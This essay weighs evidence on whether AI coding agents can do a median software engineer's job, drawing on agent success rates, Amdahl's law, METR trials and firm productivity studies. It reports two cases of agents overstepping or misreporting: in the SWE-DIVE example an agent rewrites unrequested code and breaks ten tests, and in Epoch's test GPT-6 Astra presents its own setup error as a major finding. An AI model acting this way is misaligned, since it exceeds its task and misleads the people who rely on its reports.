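Architectural judgement also includes noticing work that nobody has requested. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, Edward Yang imagines a user asking a coding agent for a simple command-line calculator. The user would be baffled if the agent also built automated tests, crash reporting and usage tracking.

But the same additions could be right in other circumstances. Yang thinks it would be negligent to release the calculator to the public without automated tests. Crash reports can be essential for a more complicated program if its developers can't reproduce the failures. Collecting usage data would be inappropriate in an open-source calculator that runs entirely on the user's computer, but could suit a company's internal tool if everyone who uses it agrees. A senior engineer works out which of these situations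 applies, whereas a helpful assistant's first obligation is to follow instructions.

Yang then considers an experienced engineer whom a large technology company has just hired to lead a project lasting several years. That person wouldn't start by writing code. They would read documents, talk to colleagues, do some small tasks and watch how the people on call deal with emergencies. Yang describes three ways in which an AI might get the same understanding:

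- Someone could write down everything relevant about the project, but they would have to do it again for each new project.
- Someone could instead give the agent general instructions for finding things out. These would be reusable, but the agent might need to talk to people, and general advice is often less useful than specific advice.
- The model could keep learning as it worked, as an employee does. This might take as long as it takes a person, since the only way to get experience of releasing a feature is to release one.

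The evidence on learning from experience is still modest. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* cites experiments on six benchmarks in which memories from other kinds of coding work improved agents' results by an average of 3.7%. General routines for checking work carried over more reliably than detailed records of particular cases, which sometimes made results worse. A lesson from one firm's payments system might mislead an agent at another firm.

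Yang expected METR's time horizons to stop following their trend once tasks required more context than the harness could supply. The horizons have kept rising, as Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. But METR's tasks require little knowledge of an organisation, so the increase doesn't really test Yang's prediction.

Some of the gap comes from how people use agents rather than what the models can do. Yang points out that users expect different behaviour from an assistant than from a senior colleague, so a model capable of acting like a senior colleague may never get the chance. The effect of the quality instructions in SlopCodeBench supports this. An agent told it would have to maintain the calculator for a year might well write the tests.

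An agent might also change more code than it needs to. In *SWE-DIVE*, Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026) gave an agent a bug from SWE-bench Verified. With the full report, the agent fixed it by changing one line, just as the human engineers had. When a simulated user described the problem only in broad terms, the agent fixed the bug but also rewrote a lot of other code, and ten tests that had passed before now failed. This was one run on one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it happens.

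### OpenAI's success rates by type of task

OpenAI has published figures on how its own staff use agents, including estimates of how often agents completed researchers' tasks without human intervention. The figures show how success varies across real work.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The differences between types of work were larger. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

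The figures are estimates from records of everyday work, not results of a controlled test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, explains an earlier version of the method. An AI agent classified each session as a success or a failure and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, which could bias the results if success is easier to confirm on some kinds of task than others. It changed the method for the November report, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

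OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The success rate would rise even with the same models if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, and it would understate the improvement if they started assigning harder ones. The rise from 23% to 46% therefore doesn't show that the agents' ability doubled.

"Without intervention" is also a strict condition. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the 25% figure as agents failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in, as an engineer's work often does after a colleague's advice.

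The gap between 79% and 25% seems to support the view that AI is good at routine work and bad at architectural work. Monitoring a training run mostly means watching for known signs of trouble. Serving code has to be fast, use little memory and handle many users at once across a large number of chips, so changing one part can affect others.

But writing serving code is different from designing a serving system. Many of the tasks may have been specific requests to make one part faster, with clear measures of success. These tasks could still be hard because they are unusual and affect many parts of the system, even if someone else had already made the architectural decisions.

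Task length could explain some of the difference. In October, the success rate fell from 46% to 35% between the two bands, which means the odds of success were multiplied by about 0.63 each time the human time doubled. At that rate, a fall from 79% to 25% would take 5.3 doublings, so the serving tasks would have to be about 39 times as long as the monitoring tasks. That could happen if a typical check took 15 minutes and a typical piece of serving code took more than a day, but task length seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

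Troubleshooting doesn't fit neatly into either routine or architectural work. OpenAI's staff said in September that agents excel at finding faults in the company's research infrastructure. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for researchers, and one team stopped holding them. Finding a fault can mean searching many parts of a system for a cause nobody has seen before, but the agent can usually check its answer quickly by seeing whether the experiment then runs. That quick check seems to explain the agents' success better than whether the work is routine or architectural, although OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to test this.

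High-level planning made up only a minimal share of the tokens OpenAI's agents wrote, though this may not mean much, since planning needs far less text than programming. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement about research and complained of "AI slop". The researchers said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped to produce key insights about the first stage of training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

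Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad request, with a person supervising, so it must have made many of the smaller design decisions itself. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair.

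### How many of these decisions the median engineer makes

If AI is bad at architecture, that matters to the forecast only to the extent that the median engineer does architectural work. Good figures on this are hard to find, but in the 2024 Microsoft survey, developers spent about 6% of their week designing new systems. The survey doesn't show how much of that time went to decisions with lasting consequences, or how often a senior colleague had the final say.

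Suppose the 6% is right and AI is better than the median engineer at the other 94% of the work. If its advantage there is as large as its disadvantage in architecture, an hour of architectural work would have to matter nearly 16 times as much as any other hour for the engineer to be better overall. That is possible for a decision like the payments split, where two engineers might spend a day each and commit the firm to 20 weeks of work. But in a firm with 20 engineers, one of the most experienced would probably make that decision, and the median engineer would more likely build part of the new service to the chosen design.

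The median engineer does make small structural decisions all the time, such as whether to extend an existing function or write a new one. SlopCodeBench suggests that agents often make these badly if nobody mentions quality, and the resulting problems build up over months. This is a better argument for the engineer than the payments split, because engineers at every level make these decisions. But human projects also deteriorate, and the developers of public Python projects may be better than the median engineer. Nobody has compared agents with ordinary engineers on the same sequence of changes.

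An agent that took over the median engineer's work could leave large architectural decisions to senior colleagues, as the median engineer does. It would need to recognise when a ticket involves such a decision and ask before going ahead. Agents don't do this reliably yet, but it takes much less skill than making the decision well. Architecture is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that agents will exceed senior engineers than to doubt that they will exceed the median one.

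## Whether doing most of the tasks amounts to doing the job

Suppose an agent handles routine tickets better than the median engineer and leaves large architectural decisions to senior colleagues, as that engineer would. The argument for the forecast still depends on its third premise, that whoever is better at most of the work is better at the job. Whether that is true depends on how the parts of the job combine. An advantage on many tasks can outweigh a weakness on a few if the results add up, but it may not if one bad step can ruin all the others.

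### Better at four steps out of five

Suppose a change at the boiler firm takes five steps, and a failure at any of them spoils the result. The table gives invented chances of success for an engineer and an agent.

| Step | Engineer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what the staff need | 90% | 98% |
| Write the code | 90% | 98% |
| Test it | 90% | 98% |
| Check the effect on other systems | 90% | 60% |
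| Release it | 90% | 98% |
| **Average** | **90%** | **90.4%** |
| **All five succeed** | **59%** | **55%** |

The agent is better at four of the five steps and slightly better on average, but it is less likely to deliver a working change. Economists call this pattern O-ring logic, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. When the steps of a job combine in this way, the third premise is false.

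If a colleague takes over the fourth step, the chance of success rises to 0.98^4 × 0.9, or 83%, which is much better than either manages alone. A firm with these numbers should use both, and adopting the agent would greatly improve its output even though the agent is worse at the job than its engineers.

The premise that doing most of the tasks amounts to doing the job is more plausible if the engineer wouldn't have done the step the agent does badly either, for example because a specialist checks every change to the billing data. It is false where the median engineer does something every week that the agent can't, such as remembering the billing export.

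### Amdahl's law

An agent that can't do the whole job can still speed up the person who does it. Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect. It is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program they can share. If AI speeds up a share *r* of working hours by a factor of *s*, and the other hours stay as they were, the overall speed-up is

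1 / ((1 − *r*) + *r*/*s*)

With *r* = 0.7 and *s* = 10, 70 of every 100 hours shrink to seven and the other 30 remain. The work now takes 37 hours, so it goes 2.7 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 30 hours, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 3.3.

| Share of hours sped up ten-fold | Extra hours of review | Hours left out of 100 | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 37 | 2.7 |
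| 70% | 15 | 52 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0 | 73 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 15 | 88 | 1.1 |

In the second row, spending 15 hours checking the agent's work has the same effect as slowing the agent from ten times human speed to about three times. The share *r* matters even more than review time, and the time-use studies leave it very uncertain, because most tickets can be routine even when most hours go to non-routine work.

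An engineer at the boiler firm might spend the remaining hours asking the finance team what counts as an unpaid visit, reading the agent's changes, deciding whether a strange payment is a bug or a refund, and being on call when the booking pages fail. Some of this work grows when code takes less time to write, because a team that produces twice as many changes has twice as many to review and release.

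### When the law misleads

The law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but in practice they change what they work on. An engineer who can get a report built in an hour will build reports that nobody would have bothered with before. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), METR separates measures of AI's effect on old tasks, on new tasks and on the value of the work, and shows that the three can differ substantially.

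Suppose that, without AI, an engineer spends ten hours a week building one custom report, worth £1,000 to the firm, and 30 hours diagnosing faults, worth £3,000. AI then cuts the time for a report to one hour but doesn't help with the faults. The engineer still spends 30 hours on faults and uses the other ten to build ten reports. The nine extra reports are less useful and are worth only £200 each.

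| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks: time for the old work, before and after | 40 hours / 31 hours | 1.3 |
| New tasks: time the new work would have taken by hand | 130 hours / 40 hours | 3.3 |
| Value: what the week's work is worth, after and before | £5,800 / £4,000 | 1.45 |

Amdahl's law gives the speedup for old tasks, which slightly understates the firm's gain. An engineer who says AI has tripled their speed could be right about the new tasks. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the typical respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, though METR saw reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

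The law also depends on the remaining hours being fixed, which they may not be. A team of four needs fewer meetings than a team of eight. An engineer who runs five agents at once doesn't wait for any of them, so the engineer's attention limits the work, not the agents' speed.

### METR's two trials

In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

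The result is out of date because the tools were from early 2025. But the gap between perceived and measured time is still a reason to be careful with surveys, including the one of 349 workers.

METR began a second trial to see how the effect was changing, and in February 2026 it announced that the design no longer worked. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR considered its data too compromised for a reliable estimate, and that some posts online had misread the outcome as an 18% productivity boost.

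The main problem was that many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR (2026) thought the trial was probably missing the most active AI users, who may gain the most, so it would tend to understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which put more people off. Some participants said they chose different kinds of task when they had an agent. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents on different tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to measure.

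If developers refuse to work without a tool, that is decent evidence that the tool is useful, but much weaker evidence that it could do the job without them.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

The most detailed evidence from inside a firm comes from a company that sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

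Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while developers worked about one more day a month. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI, yet each one still took roughly half as much of a developer's time as before.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they began using AI with how output changed over the same months for coworkers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and kept rising as they used the tools more. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 in April 2026. The rest of the increase reached everyone at the same time, so it could be due to better models, automated review or something unrelated. AI's true effect is therefore between about 1.5 and 2.09,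 though some of the study's other methods give smaller estimates.

If agents made every task they touched ten times faster, then by Amdahl's law a 1.46-fold overall gain would mean that those tasks had previously taken about 35% of working hours, and a 2.09-fold gain would mean about 58%. These estimates are crude because the amount of work in a pull request varies, but both are well short of the whole job.

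People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a target like this rewards doing so. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than maintenance. The heaviest quarter of users produced about three times as much as before, but average users produced 5% to 26% more, and light users produced no more. Heavy use may be a result of high productivity as well as a cause of it.

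Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 but only by about 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The slowdown in METR's first trial also occurred in mature projects. Many engineers maintain old systems, so the company's average probably overstates AI's benefit for the industry, and He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and its bill for Claude Code alone reached $856 per developer in April 2026, which is little compared with an engineer's salary.

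Most of the pressure was on code review. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The shares don't show the change in volume. People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, so they were not reviewing less, but the number merged without any human review rose roughly nine-fold.

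Two short-term measures showed no drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. Neither measure would detect code whose structure slowly gets harder to change. If quality did hold up, some of the human review was unnecessary, and the human hours that limit the overall speed-up under Amdahl's law can shrink further than sceptics expect.

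*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found less clear evidence of the same shift in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. A second person reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

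### More code than releases

A company can merge twice as many code changes without its customers getting twice as much software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain in coding from AI tools carries through to released software. They used the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers and Microsoft's records of when those developers adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because by 2026 few developers remained who had never used AI.

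| What they counted | After adopting all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The three generations of AI coding systems are tools that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The first raised the number of commits by 40%, the first two together by 140%, and all three by 180%. Each generation had a much smaller effect on releases than on code.

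Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. To see what that implies, suppose that code and human effort matter equally at some stage, and that AI multiplies the amount of code by *x* while human effort stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

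(½ × *x*^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from the estimate of 0.25, and the equal weights are only for illustration. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%, because people become the bottleneck.

The estimate covers 2022 to early 2026, and agents have since taken on more of the later stages. Releases are also a rough measure of finished software. A team that publishes a new version every month may put three times as much into each one as before, and the count would stay the same. The study also excludes software that firms write for their own use, like the boiler firm's customer pages.

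The researchers tried to avoid this problem by looking at what people use. They found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps during their first three months had not. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. Either the additional apps are poor or people have no time for them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

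None of this shows that an agent would be worse than a person at the later stages. A firm may require a human to approve each release for legal reasons or out of habit, and the approval would delay the work however good the agent was. The study measures what AI adds while people keep their present roles, so it provides evidence about the staffing reading of the forecast but rather little about the job reading.

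### Two thirds of the criteria

Epoch AI has tested more directly whether AI can do its employees' jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, plus a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

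Most of these tasks aren't programming, so they can't establish how good AI is at software engineering. They are useful because the work is judged by an employer's own standard.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it. The unmet criteria also tend to be the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models.

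An employee who received that draft would have to notice the mistake, work out its cause and run the experiment again. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write from scratch, while an AI's draft takes two hours to check and five to repair. Using the draft saves three hours, a speed-up of only 1.4 times. If the repairs take half an hour, the speed-up is four times. If drafts become so reliable that nobody checks them, the employee spends no time on the report. The speed-up therefore grows most when AI goes from nearly good enough to good enough to use unchecked.

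Epoch removed one task, making simple charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work.

If Epoch drops every task that AI has mastered, AI will always fail the ones that are left. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. This doesn't show how far off they were, because a model that finishes nothing to standard could be one release or a year away from doing the job.

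Freelance work shows the same pattern, with success rates that are lower but rising very fast. The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects in fields such as 3D modelling, video, data analysis and web apps, and people judge whether each result is as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5, since superseded, met that standard on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index started.

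People who use the newest models every day disagree about how close they come to doing a whole job. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and called it one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most computer-based intellectual tasks. But he explicitly excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. This exclusion applies less to software engineering, which involves more computer work than most jobs, though meetings still take up a good part of the week.

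### Why developer jobs kept growing

Bessen found that the number of software developers in the United States had grown by more than 400,000 since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and stood at a record in February 2026. If AI could already replace the median engineer, one might expect firms to employ fewer engineers.

His explanation is that demand for software has grown faster than developers' productivity, which he measures as the country's software output per developer, adjusted for price changes. Productivity grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Output grew by about 9.3% a year. At those rates, firms need about 3% more developers each year, even though each piece of software takes less labour.

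Bessen acknowledges that three years are too few to establish that AI caused the faster growth. The longer history supports him better. Between 2003 and 2025, better tools, cloud computing and open-source code raised output per developer by 150%, and employment rose as well.

The pattern doesn't have to last. Nineteenth-century machines removed most of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, but employment in textiles kept growing for decades because cheaper cloth sold so well. By the middle of the twentieth century people had enough cloth, and further savings in labour reduced employment. Bessen thinks software could reach the same point, but doesn't expect it soon.

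### Junior and mid-level engineers

The total number of jobs can grow while some kinds of job disappear. If agents take over routine tickets, the people who mostly did them should lose their jobs first, and in many firms those are the juniors. The labour statistics from July fit this view, with fewer openings for junior programmers and more for senior ones. So does an older trend that Bessen mentions. The job title "computer programmer", traditionally someone who wrote code to another person's specification, has declined for decades while "software developer" has grown.

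Weak junior hiring may also have causes other than agents. Firms hired heavily for about a decade, and beginners are the easiest to stop recruiting when a boom ends. AI also makes it harder to tell from a test exercise whether an applicant can program, which hurts people with no past work to show.

Some practitioners think juniors are becoming more valuable. Willison (2026) quotes the findings of a retreat on the future of software engineering organised by Thoughtworks, a software consultancy. Participants thought that AI helps juniors become net contributors sooner, and that juniors are better with the tools than seniors because they have fewer habits to unlearn. They worried more about mid-level engineers who started during the hiring boom and may never have learned the fundamentals. According to the findings, this group makes up most of the industry.

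If so, the median engineer belongs to it. However, the findings are opinions, and nobody can check what experience they are based on because the retreat's rules kept the speakers anonymous.

Data on who gains from AI don't clearly support either side. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a study of some 160,000 programmers in which the less experienced used AI most but only seasoned developers became more productive. The data run to the end of 2024, before most people had coding agents. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 27% among ordinary engineers and 42% among senior ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers gained most, at 86%, probably because many had written little code before.

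A fall in junior hiring would also make the median engineer more experienced, because the profession would have fewer beginners. AI would then have to be better to exceed the median.

### Jobs and ability can move separately

Whether developer employment rises or falls doesn't show whether AI is better than the median engineer, because employment also depends on how demand for software responds to price. Suppose AI multiplies each developer's output by *g* and the price of software falls in proportion. If the price elasticity of demand is *e*, meaning that a 1% lower price makes people buy about *e*% more, then the number of developers changes by a factor of *g*^(*e* − 1).

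| Output per developer | Change in jobs if *e* = 0.5 | Change in jobs if *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | −15% | +18% |
| 3 times | −42% | +73% |

An assistant that helps with only a third of working hours and couldn't do anyone's job could therefore eliminate one job in seven if customers didn't want much more software. A far more capable assistant could arrive during a hiring boom. Whether jobs grow or shrink depends on *e*, which describes customers' demand for software.

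The formula stops working if AI needs no people at all, because then extra demand creates no jobs. Short of that, firms may keep engineers for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a contract that requires a named person to approve changes to a customer's data.

Employment also reacts slowly. Firms set their hiring budgets months ahead, and most would want to see an agent work for a while before leaving a job unfilled. Bessen's figures end in February 2026, before the release of the models that can finish tasks that take a person a working week, so they can't reflect what those models can do.
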